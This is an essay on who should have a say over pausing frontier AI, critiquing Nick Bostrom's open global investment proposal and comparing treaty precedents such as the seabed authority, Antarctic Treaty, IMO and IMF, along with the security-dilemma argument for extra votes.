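The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes what he calls open global investment, in which companies would continue to develop AGI and people around the world could buy shares in them. Governments would promise not to seize the companies. The country where a company is based would regulate it and could stop it from developing or releasing an unsafe model. Bostrom thinks the present arrangement roughly resembles this proposal and that governments could move closer to it.

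His case for it is mostly practical. Countries already have laws protecting property, and these may be more reliable than new institutions created for AGI. Foreign governments could buy shares instead of starting rival projects, and a share of the profits might make them less desperate to win a race. He gives votes to investors because he thinks it would make powerful people less likely to fight over AGI, and his argument doesn't require the claim that investors deserve power.

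In Bostrom's example, everyone in the world could buy Class A shares with one vote each. Class B shares would have 10 votes and Class C shares 1,000, and a company might sell these only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. It might also give Class C shares to its founders. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative, and that ideally both profits and votes would be spread widely. One merit of the restriction is that it would use votes to reward countries for reducing the danger. But a country that accepted the framework and had no money to invest would still get no votes.

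He describes the result as a dual veto, because a company could decide not to build a dangerous system and its host government could forbid it. A government project would have only one veto. The second veto is an advantage if the company and government would worry about different things. A Kenyan without shares, however, would have no say in either veto, since she could not vote in the company or in American elections.

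### Checking the fairness figures

Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than a national project, and uses the Gini coefficient, G, to compare them. The coefficient is based on the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on own between them. If B is the area under the curve, G = 1 − 2B. G is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and almost 1 if one person owns everything.

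Bostrom assumes that every American has an equal share in an American project and nobody else has any. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 100%. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, or 0.021. G is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.021, or about 0.96, which matches Bostrom's figure.

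He presents his figure for world share ownership, 0.90–0.92, as an estimate. He starts with a 2022 figure of 0.889 for all wealth and raises it because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for instance, the richest 1% own 54% of public shares but about 35% of all wealth.

The estimate may be too low. If a fraction q of the world's people own any shares, and the coefficient among those owners is g, the coefficient for everyone is 1 − q(1 − g). If g is 0.8, the world figure is 0.92 only if 40% of humanity own shares, directly or through a fund. If 25% do, the figure is 0.95, and if 15% do, it is 0.97, which is worse than the American project's. So the ranking depends on q and g, neither of which Bostrom estimates.

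The comparison also depends on which national project one picks. If a country or group shares a project equally among its own people, the coefficient is one minus its share of the world's population. An Indian project would have a coefficient of about 0.82, which is better than Bostrom's estimate for world shareholding. Forethought's nine founding countries contain roughly 9% of the world's people, so an equally shared project of theirs would have a coefficient of about 0.91. An American project is one of the most likely alternatives to world shareholding, but it is also an easy one to beat on equality.

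Shares with extra votes change the result much more. Suppose a company has 900 million Class A shares, 90 million Class B shares and 10 million Class C shares. The Class C shares are 1% of the total but carry 10 billion of the 11.8 billion votes, or 85%. If a few hundred founders and early backers hold them, and the other votes are spread as evenly as Bostrom thinks world shareholding is, the coefficient for votes is about 0.99. Anthropic's arrangement is milder, with seven people holding 50.1% of the ordinary votes, but it would still give 0.95–0.96 on the same assumption. Such companies might still share profits more widely than an American project would, but not votes.

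The figure for the American project is also too low. Bostrom himself calls it optimistic to assume that all Americans would have equal influence, noting that Harry Truman did not know about the atomic bomb project while he was vice president. A secret government project could leave power with a few officials, and its coefficient for votes would then be close to 1 as well.

Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, but argues that they would probably have even less under an American government project or a private company closed to outside investors. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to buy their own, and could let them decide how to vote those shares.

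This is a good reply to someone who wants a national project on grounds of fairness, but it works less well as a defence of buying votes. A country with 0.5% of the world's people would have to spend $5 billion to get 0.5% of a company worth $1 trillion, and with extra votes for the founders it would get much less than 0.5% of the power. If it bought newly issued shares, its money would also help fund the AI it was worried about. One reader suggested that countries avoid this by buying only from existing shareholders. They would still be paying for a say in whether their own people live, which people normally get without paying.

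Under Bostrom's model, governments could have the last word on safety. He expects them to set the rules, and says the model is compatible with an international agency for standards and enforcement. Investors could then use the votes they paid for to decide a company's business, while everyone at risk had an equal say, through their governments and without buying votes, in how much danger the company could create.

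### Wei Dai's objection

When Bostrom's paper appeared on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, objected that the model seemed to legitimise giving founders and early investors extra influence over the future, or at least enormous profits. Dai thinks these people did harm by making a catastrophe more likely.

Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion, to avoid adding to the danger. By the time of the exchange, Anthropic was planning a round at $170 billion. As Dai remembered the offer, the money would have gone through an investment vehicle whose manager held all the votes, so investing would have given Dai no say in the company.

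Bostrom replied that rewards elsewhere in the economy have little to do with whether people make catastrophes more or less likely. He said one could argue for a presumption against retroactively confiscating the gains of people who invested under the existing rules. He suggested that moral praise and blame might be a better response to what they did. Governments could still tax them more, perhaps with an extra 10 percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion, though he thought a rate close to 100% would be incompatible with his model.

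Bostrom has a fair point about the money. Someone who bought shares legally in 2021 could reasonably expect to keep them, and a government that took them would make other investors nervous. But Dai also objected to investors' extra influence, and Bostrom's reply only partly addresses that objection. The existing rules never promised investors a larger say in whether the world pauses AI, so denying them one does not confiscate anything.

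Dai also worried that although a tax on profits would discourage early investment in the next dangerous technology, someone who mainly wanted the influence might be happy to pay it.

Another reader thought Dai could have invested and still criticised the company publicly, since one small investor makes little difference. Someone else replied that early investors had mattered more than later ones, and that investors who criticise the company risk being excluded from future rounds. Investors also lose money if they campaign for regulation that lowers the company's value. This is a problem for the claim that investors have the strongest incentive to decide well. They have a strong incentive to protect the value of their shares, which encourages good decisions only when those decisions are also profitable.

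### When the money would outweigh the lives

If the investors' stake counts in full, one measure of its size is the more than $3 trillion that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to future spending. Bloomberg compiled the figure, and the Chinese technology site IT Home reported it on 31 October 2026. About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases.

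The companies' $3 trillion can be compared with the lives of the 8.2 billion people now alive, valued at $10 million each, close to the figure American regulators use. If going ahead rather than pausing raises the chance that everyone dies by p, the expected loss is p × 8.2 billion × $10 million. This equals $3 trillion when p is about 0.0037%, or 1 in 27,000, so the companies' money is the larger stake only if the added risk is smaller than that. At $1 million a life, the break-even point is about 1 in 2,700.

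Some people inside the AI companies put the risk at 10%, about 2,700 times the break-even risk. The lives would still be the larger stake if that estimate were a thousand times too high.

The $3 trillion figure probably overstates what a pause would cost the five companies. They could still run existing models in many of the data centres, and could sell or cancel others. If they lost a fifth of the money, the break-even risk would fall to about 1 in 137,000. Some of the spending has little to do with AI, including Meta's consumer devices and Alphabet's and Amazon's payments for content.

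Other omissions understate the investors' stake. The count leaves out the companies' existing leases and debts, and every other company, including Anthropic, whose computing commitments Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. Shareholders could also lose much more than the companies have committed. If a pause cut the total value of shares by $30 trillion, the break-even risk would be 1 in 2,700, at a value of $10 million per life.

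The companies also chose nearly all of these commitments and can add to them quickly. Alphabet's commitments now exceed $1 trillion, almost eight times the total a year earlier. If votes followed commitments, its votes would have grown almost eightfold over that year, while the number of people at risk hardly changed.

The most important omission is the benefit of AI to everyone else. In the same discussion, Bostrom argued that most people can expect to live only a few more decades without AGI, but might live extremely long and much better lives with AGI that shares their values. He thought this could make AGI worth the risk to an individual even if the chance of success were quite small. The person he was answering would refuse even 99 to 1 odds of a wonderful future, because the bet would be made on behalf of people who had never agreed to it.

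If Bostrom is right, the farmer may have more to lose from a long pause than from continued AI development, and comparing $3 trillion with the lives at risk would miss most of what matters to her. But she has this interest whether or not she owns shares. It gives her a reason to vote against a pause, and it doesn't justify giving the investor more votes than she has.

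## Treaty bodies that give active or invested states more power

Someone who wants investors to have more votes over AI could also point to treaties. Governments have agreed to give extra power to the states that invest most in seabed mining, do research in Antarctica, provide the most shipping, or pay the most into the International Monetary Fund (IMF). States earn much of this power through their own choices. If the reason they get it is that self-incurred stakes deserve a greater say, these are four good precedents for giving more power to the states that build frontier AI.

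### Seats for investors in seabed mining

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's waters, which international law treats as the common heritage of humankind. It has 172 member states, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), and 36 of them sit on its Council. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) reserves four Council seats for states from among the eight that have invested most in seabed mining, four for large consumers of the metals, and four for countries that export them, mostly from mines on land. The other 24 go to developing countries with special interests and to the world's regions.

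If the Council cannot reach consensus, an important decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any one chamber can still block it. The investors, the consumers and the exporters each form a chamber, and the developing countries in the other seats form a fourth. Three investing states can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support.

Mining plans get even more protection. Once an expert commission recommends a plan, the Council has to approve it unless two-thirds of the voting members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two votes are enough to prevent a majority in a chamber of four, so a plan could go ahead with 34 of the 36 members against it, as long as two investing states were in favour. Two consumers or two exporters could also prevent its rejection. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally passes after 60 days.

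The seabed mining arrangement would suit an AI developer that wanted a veto over a pause. Mining also puts more than the investors at risk, since scientists are very unsure how it would affect life on the deep seabed. Forty-six countries now want a moratorium or a precautionary pause.

But the history of the rule suggests that investment was not the main reason for this power. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention already reserved four seats for large investors, but it did not include the chambers. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified it, nearly all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). Most of the states that could afford to mine the seabed had stayed out, and without them the Authority would have had little to govern. The 1994 agreement added the chambers, and its preamble gives universal participation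 as the aim. The blocking power was a concession to get rich countries to join. They could have demanded it before investing anything in the seabed, as long as they were able to mine without the treaty.

The Authority has also done little to check who the largest investors are. In a list of eligible states, the International Seabed Authority (2026) says it asked those states for updated information before this year's election, got three replies, and left its 1995 list unchanged. The Netherlands is on the list because it was among the eight largest investors in 1995, but it now has no exploration contract and sponsors no company that has one. Yet *Election to Fill Vacancies in the Council* (International Seabed Authority, 2026) shows that it held an investor's seat in 2023 and 2025, and it will hold one again in 2028 and 2029. If the seats were meant to reward states for having a lot at stake,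 someone would probably measure those stakes.

Most rich countries joined after 1994, but the United States never did. The agreement reserves a consumer's seat for the country that had the largest economy in November 1994, which was the United States. Italy won that seat for 2027–2030 on the understanding that it would give it up if the United States joined, according to the International Seabed Authority's election decision (2026).

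The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied under American law to mine in international waters. It expects a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Authority's head has warned that mining with only one country's permission would break international law. The investing states on the Council still have their blocking power, but the United States, which the seat was meant to attract, may license mining by itself.

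### Votes for research in Antarctica

Any UN member can join *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), but only some of its parties make decisions. The twelve original signatories have this power permanently. Under Article IX, a state that joined later has it only while it demonstrates its interest by "conducting substantial research activity there", for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, counts 58 parties, of which 29 can vote. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a measure.

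The Antarctic rule comes closest of the four to rewarding a self-created stake, because a state has to do research in Antarctica before it gets a vote. But doing research also shows that a state knows something about the place and will spend money on a purpose the parties share, so the rule could equally be based on expertise or contribution.

The treaty also limits what a state can gain from its activity. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica before 1959. Under Article IV, nothing that anyone does while the treaty is in force can support a claim to territory, so a state that builds a station may earn a vote but not territory. Without Article IV, each new station would have threatened the other claimants and given them a reason to build more.

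The research rule still gives states a reason to build stations. Canada applied for voting status in 2021. At the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, Russia doubted that Canada did enough research, partly because it had no Antarctic infrastructure. That gives Canada a reason to build a station whether or not its scientists need one. The meeting failed to agree on Canada's application and on those of Belarus and Türkiye. The Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* notes that scientific capacity is in theory the only test, but that in practice rivalry between blocs affects the applications of Canada and Belarus.

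A veto favours whatever happens when states do not agree. In Antarctica this is mostly restraint, because the treaty and a later protocol already prohibit military bases, nuclear explosions and mining. A veto can also stop the parties from adding protections. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) reports that an overwhelming majority at the Hiroshima meeting wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species because it is losing sea ice, but the meeting agreed only on weaker steps. AI development, by contrast, continues if states do not agree, so giving each active state a veto would make it harder to stop.

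Malaysia led the outsiders' campaign against the treaty. Its prime minister raised the matter at the UN in 1982, and the next year Malaysia put Antarctica on the General Assembly's agenda. This was uncomfortable for the group that The Christian Science Monitor called a "club" in its headline, *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'*. In a 1984 General Assembly debate, Antigua and Barbuda pointed out that many developing countries could not have taken part in 1959 because they were not yet independent. It said that expecting them to obey decisions made without them was "not only unfair" but "unjust".

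According to the United Nations (2025), the treaty's members replied that they were keeping the peace and protecting the environment, and that any state could sign. The first reply is good, since Antarctica has stayed peaceful. The second doesn't resolve Antigua's objection, because signing doesn't bring a vote, and a poor country would also need money for polar research to get one.

The members let in some of the larger outsiders, including India and Brazil in 1983 and China in 1985. Beck concludes in *Antarctica and the United Nations* that the UN debates, which ran until 2005, mainly reaffirmed the treaty system. Malaysia signed the treaty in 2011 and still has no vote.

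### Seats for shipping states

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a Council of 40 states. Ten seats go to the states with the largest interest in providing international shipping services, ten to those with the largest interest in seaborne trade, and twenty to states that have other special interests and also represent the main regions. MarineLink's *2026-2027 IMO Council Elected* (2025) lists China, Greece, Japan, Liberia, Panama and the United States among the first ten.

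Liberia and Panama are on the list because they register a lot of ships, most of which belong to foreigners. In 1959 the other members left both countries off the IMO's safety committee, although its rules reserved seats for the largest ship-owning nations. The two countries objected, and in 1960 the International Court of Justice advised that registered tonnage was the proper measure of ship-owning. So a country can gain standing in shipping by registering foreign-owned ships, even though the foreign owners have most of the money at stake.

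The reserved seats matter less than they seem to, because the Council mainly runs the organisation. It acts for the full membership between meetings, but the IMO's founding convention does not let it recommend rules on safety and pollution to governments. Only the Assembly, where every member has a vote, can do that. The safety committee that once left out Liberia and Panama is now open to every member. The states with the most ships therefore have more influence over the agency's budget and staff, but not over its rules on the dangers ships pose to everybody else.

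A large shipping interest does not guarantee a seat on the Council of the International Maritime Organization. The Assembly elects the Council, and in November 2025 Britain successfully campaigned to keep Russia off it. In 2021 the members agreed to enlarge the Council to 52, which would bring in more states with smaller shipping interests, but too few had ratified the change for it to apply to the 2025 election.

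### The IMF's quotas

The IMF lends to countries that have trouble paying their foreign bills. Each member pays in a quota, and its quota determines most of its votes. A formula guides the size of the quota:

(0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is the country's share of the world total. Openness measures the country's trade and other payments across borders, and variability measures how much its foreign income and capital flows change from year to year. The exponent slightly favours small countries.

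Openness and variability, which reflect a country's exposure to the world economy, make up 45% of the formula. Suppose two countries each have 2% of world GDP and 1% of reserves. One trades heavily and has 4% of both openness and variability, and the other has 1% of both. Before the exponent, the formula gives the trading country 2.85% and the other 1.5%. Governments partly choose how much their countries trade, so this is a self-incurred stake that earns votes.

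A country with a larger IMF quota gets more votes, but it also has to pay in more money, which the IMF can lend to others. An AI company that spends $50 billion on its own data centres puts nothing into a common fund. The quota rule would be a precedent for AI if companies earned votes by paying for something everybody could use, such as safety research or insurance against disasters.

The United States has about 16.5% of the IMF's votes. Changing quotas or amending the IMF's founding articles takes 85%, so the United States can block either on its own. China has about 6% and could not block them even together with Japan. The United States has less than three times China's votes, yet it alone has a veto. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that a voter's power can differ from its voting weight. A voter with one vote who faces three voters with two votes each has no power at all, because any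 two of the others make a majority. They think the difference hardly matters in large electorates, but it would matter in a small AI body with a high threshold for stopping work.

Outsiders complain that the quotas are out of date. China's is less than half of what the formula would give it. In 2010 the members agreed to move about 6% of quotas towards emerging economies, but the reform took five years to come into force because the US Congress delayed approving it. In 2023 they agreed to raise every quota by 50%, which leaves the shares unchanged. The United States can block changes to quotas, including any that would end its veto.

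### Four other grounds for power

States with extra power in these bodies can usually defend it by saying that they pay for the body, know the subject, own what it governs, or could leave, without mentioning what they could lose. Frontier AI states and companies can make all of these arguments too, but the arguments don't justify the same powers.

Paying for an institution justifies some control over how it spends the money. The seabed agreement gives the five largest financial contributors seats on the Authority's Finance Committee for as long as the Authority depends on members' payments. It also bars committee members from having a financial interest in anything on which they make recommendations. If AI companies paid for an international safety institute, they could reasonably ask how it spent the money, but not ask to help decide whether their own models were safe.

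AI companies' expertise justifies hearing them, since a body that ignored what they know about their models would make worse decisions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want experts to gain influence only by persuading voters, and they reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people several votes each. But they allow that it may be acceptable to give better-informed people more power if everybody wants the same thing and people differ only in how much they know.

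Almost nobody wants extinction, but people can still disagree about how much risk of it to accept for faster growth or new medicines, and developers gain more from continuing development than most people do. The exception therefore doesn't seem to apply to extinction. Even if it did, independent scientists would have a better claim to the extra votes than the companies.

The International Seabed Authority's Council can hardly overrule its expert commission when the commission recommends approving a mining plan. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a panel of engineers could approve a dangerous model against the wishes of most governments. A safer rule would let experts stop a training run but not approve one alone.

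A developer that owns its models can refuse to hand them to an international project, or ask to be paid for them, but ownership doesn't give it the right to decide how much danger other people must live with.

Frontier states get their greatest bargaining power from being able to refuse to join a treaty, since a pause on AI would achieve little without the United States and China. But the party with less at stake in the treaty often has more of this power. Suppose a pause would cost two countries $200 billion each in lost growth. The first values the reduced risk at $150 billion, so it would lose $50 billion by joining, and its threat to stay out is believable. The second values the reduced risk at $500 billion, so it would gain $300 billion by joining. It has six times as much at stake, but its threat to stay out is weak because carrying it out would mostly hurt itself.

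The first country will join if the others offer it something worth more than $50 billion. Money, access to the technology or a promise of military protection could work just as well as votes. Votes on the pause are a bad thing to offer, because the country could use them to end the pause that the offer was meant to secure.

A party can bargain like this only if it has a good alternative. Forethought recounts that when the United States founded Intelsat, European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, saw that they could not, and took the best terms they could get. It notes that the United States needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Kenya has no such leverage, although an AI disaster would be just as bad for Kenyans.

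Companies have less of this power than states. A state can refuse to sign a treaty, but a company has to obey the law wherever it operates. It can threaten to move, but that threat matters only if some country with enough electricity and chips stays outside the treaty.

### Seats for AI states and companies

Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested in 2023 that work on superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's 35-member board reserves about ten seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, but each has only one vote and no veto. An AI agency on this model would give the United States and China seats without letting either of them block an inspection alone.

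Other proposals go much further. In the treaty scenario where the heads of government of frontier nations decide whether to halt, countries without frontier developers have no vote. The case for the 52% American share in Forethought's proposed AGI project rests on the US's power to walk away, so it would weaken if the US came to want a deal more than its allies did.

The UN has separated expert advice on AI from voting power. In 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI whose 40 members serve as individuals, not for their governments. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and the panel's findings are not binding. Researchers at AI companies can influence governments through the panel without their employers gaining any formal power.

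Few treaty bodies let businesses vote. The main exception is the International Labour Organization, where each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, each with a separate vote. An AI body that gave developers seats on this model would have to give as many seats to people who bear the risks but own none of the companies.

Governments have already tried tying power over a shared danger to the activity that causes it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under its original rules, tightening the limits needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties, together accounting for at least half of all parties' use of the chemicals. The heaviest users could therefore join together to block a faster phase-out. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the usage test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries.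 They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to safer chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

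## Security exposure in a race the claimant helps to create

A country that gives up frontier AI might have reason to fear that a rival will secretly keep developing it and use it against that country, so its government may ask for more say over a pause than other governments get. Countries that gave up ozone-depleting chemicals had little reason to fear this kind of cheating.

Suppose ten countries vote on a pause, and only one of them has frontier companies. Thieves want that country's models, because copying a trained model's files costs almost nothing, while making the model cost billions. Saboteurs want to damage its data centres, and a powerful rival is designing military AI largely with it in mind. The other nine countries risk less by voting for a pause, because if the rival cheats, they might carry on much as before, while the leading country could lose a war or its independence.

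Security exposure gives a country a better argument than the investor has. Nobody can compensate a country for losing its independence, and a government can't hand its duty to protect its citizens over to foreign voters.

### What governments say

American officials often start from this premise. In his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls it a national security imperative for the United States to achieve and keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" in a statement the White House (2025) released with the plan.

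They reject the idea of an international body, so they do not ask for extra votes in one. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told a UN debate in September 2025 that the United States rejected every effort by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. He said much the same at a summit in New Delhi five months later, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The September 2026 accord with the AI companies follows the same approach. Under it, each company runs its own safety controls, has an internal team check them, hires an outside auditor, and reports to a committee of its own board, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, all of which can cross borders,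 but no foreign government has any part in them.

Kratsios has also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. If he is right, security is a large part of what is at stake, and the leading states may well have more of it to lose than others, but if AI could kill everyone, people's stakes are roughly equal again. The security claim therefore depends on a low estimate of existential risk, a danger that other countries want to vote on.

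China's government frames its position in terms of equality. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. President Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards in July 2026, and at a meeting in Shenzhen that November he urged the United States to work with China to keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told the same meeting that he opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI.

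An equal right to develop AI is worth much more to China than to Kenya, which can't afford to use it. It also doesn't provide an equal say over the danger. If every country may build whatever it can, a Kenyan has no more influence over a Chinese model than over an American one.

### How precautions become threats

In May 2026 the US Department of War made agreements with eight AI companies to run their models on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents this as making the American military the leading AI-enabled fighting force. American commanders may sincerely see the agreements as defensive, but a Chinese general has to plan for what the models could do. A model that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in Chinese software.

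Suppose China responds by speeding up its own military AI. American officials notice, conclude that they were right to worry, and speed up again. After a few rounds, each government has good evidence that the other is dangerous, and its own precautions produced some of that evidence.

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to meet the second condition. It is less clear that AI favours attackers in the long run, since defenders can use the same models.

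The dilemma can trap two governments that would both prefer to stop. Suppose each can pause or race, with the following invented risks:

- If both race, there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone.
- If only one races, the chance of catastrophe is 6%, and the state that paused also has a 20% chance of losing its independence.
- If both pause, the chance of catastrophe is 1%.

The table gives the total risk to one of the states, in percentage points, by adding its chance of extinction to its chance of losing independence. This counts losing independence as just as bad as extinction, which favors the security claim.

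| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 1 | 26 |
| This state races | 6 | 10 |

Each government does better to match its rival, so it has to guess whether the rival will pause or race. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing carries a risk of p + 26(1 − p) and racing a risk of 6p + 10(1 − p). Pausing is better only if p is above 16/21, or about 76%. Two governments that are each 70% sure the other will pause will therefore both race, and each will face a risk of 10 instead of the 1 they would face if both paused.

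Now suppose that inspectors could catch cheating early enough for the other state to restart its programme, cutting its chance of losing independence from 20% to 5%. Pausing alone then carries a risk of 11, and a government should pause if it is more than about 17% sure that its rival will too. Inspection directly addresses the fear of cheating in a way that extra votes would not, because a government with 55% of the votes still wouldn't know whether its rival was cheating.

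The table leaves out the other 190 or so countries. When the two states race, the chance of catastrophe for these countries also rises from 1% to 10%, and nothing they do affects it.

It also assumes that neither state wants to win for its own sake. Suppose a government considers a lead worth six points of risk. Racing against a rival that has paused is then equivalent to no risk, compared with one point for pausing, so the government will race whatever its rival does. Some of Trump's remarks sound as if he values a lead in this way. Two days after his summit with Xi in September 2026, he refused to put "brakes" on AI and gave as his reason that "we're leading China by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He may think the lead keeps Americans safe. But if a government would keep racing even after its rival had verifiably stopped, it can't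 blame the race on that rival.

### Starting, joining and staying out

One can find the self-created part of a state's exposure by asking how exposed it would be if it had not built frontier AI. The risks that its models will be stolen or its data centres sabotaged are entirely self-created, because those models and data centres would not otherwise exist. Danger from a rival's military AI is self-created only to the extent that the rival built it in response to the state's own AI.

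Suppose a leading state faces a 12% chance of a serious attack in the next decade. Four percentage points come from people who want to steal or wreck its AI models, five from weapons its rival built in response to the state's AI programme, and three from weapons the rival would have built anyway. A neighbour without frontier AI might face only the last three points. If so, the leading state's own programme causes all nine points of the extra exposure that is supposed to earn it extra say. In reality, some of the extra exposure would have other causes, since a superpower has enemies whether or not it builds AI.

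A state that starts a race therefore has a weak claim to a greater say. A state that joins one under threat has a better claim, provided that its fears were well founded and staying out was not a reasonable option, because its exposure to the first state's AI is imposed on it. But its own programme still gives thieves something to steal and makes everyone else, including the first state, less safe.

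No government will admit to having started the race. American officials can point to China's 2017 announcement that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese officials can reply that American companies built the first very large models, and that the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, which gave China a strong reason to build its own industry. Both sides have their facts right, and each can describe its own programme as a response to the other's.

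Some states are exposed to the AI race without taking part in it. Kenya has no frontier developer, but a criminal using somebody else's model could shut down its hospitals. Britain takes part to a limited extent, because Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. In late November 2026 an attack hit the British ministry that pays benefits and pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work.

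Attacks like these make it doubtful that the frontier states are the most exposed. They have more models to steal, but also the best engineers and early access to the newest models for defence. A poor country with old software and few security staff may be much easier to hurt.

### Hungary and the Danube

Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state cannot plead necessity to excuse breaking an obligation if it contributed to the situation. The state must also show that the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The plea fails if the breach would seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the state owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

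In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in what is now Slovakia and at Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary stopped work in 1989, arguing that the project threatened Budapest's drinking water and the wetlands along the river. The International Court of Justice ruled on the dispute in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* in 1997.

The judges accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but found that the dangers were neither certain enough nor imminent in 1989 and that Hungary had other ways of dealing with them. They added that Hungary could not have pleaded necessity anyway, because it had "helped, by act or omission to bring it about". Hungary presumably knew the state of the science when it signed the treaty. In 1983 it asked for the work to be slowed, and in early 1989 asked for it to be sped up, three months before suspending the project.

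No treaty limits frontier AI yet, but suppose states agreed on one and a leading state broke it, pleading necessity because its rival was about to overtake it. Under the Commission's commentary, a state loses this plea if its contribution to the situation was substantial rather than incidental, and years at the front of the race would probably count as substantial. A state that joined late with a small programme might keep the plea. It would still have to show that restarting its programme did not seriously impair an essential interest of the international community, which would be difficult if the programme might kill people everywhere. This second condition is more useful for AI because it applies regardless of who started the race.

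Even a successful plea would only have excused Hungary for stopping work, without giving it any power over the other bank of the river.

After Hungary withdrew, Czechoslovakia went ahead with its own version of the project, and in October 1992 it diverted the Danube, taking 80–90% of the water from the shared stretch before returning it further down. The judges ruled that the diversion was unlawful too, and that Hungary, despite its breach, kept its basic right to a fair share of the river. A state that helped to start an AI race could similarly lose an excuse without losing the ordinary say that its people share with everyone else.

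### Provoking a fight in a crowded bar

Suppose a man in a bar taunts a stranger until the stranger comes at him with a knife. Most people would feel that the man has a weaker claim to use a knife himself than someone who had been drinking quietly. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal law, denies the right to use deadly force to a person who provoked the attack in order to kill or seriously injure the attacker. In many legal systems, someone who started a fight regains the right to defend himself if he clearly tries to leave and the other person keeps coming.

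Hardly any government builds AI in order to provoke an attack, so a frontier state would keep its right of self-defence under the Code's test. The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan also distinguishes provokers from aggressors, since taunting a stranger doesn't permit him to use a knife. Likewise, building data centres does not entitle a state's rival to bomb them, and the state may defend them if the rival tries.

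The other people in the bar matter more. If the man defends himself by throwing a grenade, he kills them too, and they have a complaint even if he did nothing to provoke the stranger. A right of self-defence allows someone to harm an attacker, but it gives him little licence to endanger bystanders, and it certainly doesn't let him decide for them how much danger to accept. If racing to build frontier AI puts everybody at risk, even a state that joined the race entirely because of threats can't justify that risk to Kenyans by pointing to its rival.

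Under the rule about leaving the fight, a state that offers to stop if its rival does, and lets inspectors check, is like the man trying to leave. Neither the United States nor China has gone that far. Xi's proposals sound closer to it than Trump's, but Chinese companies are still racing. The two leaders did agree in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

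### Stopping alone, shared blame and citizens

A frontier state can reply that none of this helps if it stops and its rival doesn't. In the invented table, pausing alone raised a state's risk from 10 to 26, so a state can reasonably refuse to do it. But a vote on a joint pause is about whether both should stop, which would cut each state's risk from 10 to 1. The fear of stopping alone is therefore a reason to insist on inspection and equal treatment, not to give one side more votes.

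A second reply is that blame is shared and nobody can measure it. If weights depended on who started the race, the United States and China would first argue about 2017 and 2022. Equal votes avoid this because they don't require anyone to apportion blame. States that want extra weight for their exposure need to show how much of it they caused. If neither the United States nor China can show this and both get extra weight anyway, the countries that played no part in the race lose voting share.

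The reply about citizens is harder to answer. Children in Ohio and Chengdu did not choose the race, but if their governments' rivalry leads to war, their homes may be among the first targets. This exposure is imposed on them, partly by their own governments, and it adds to the danger they share with children in Kenya.

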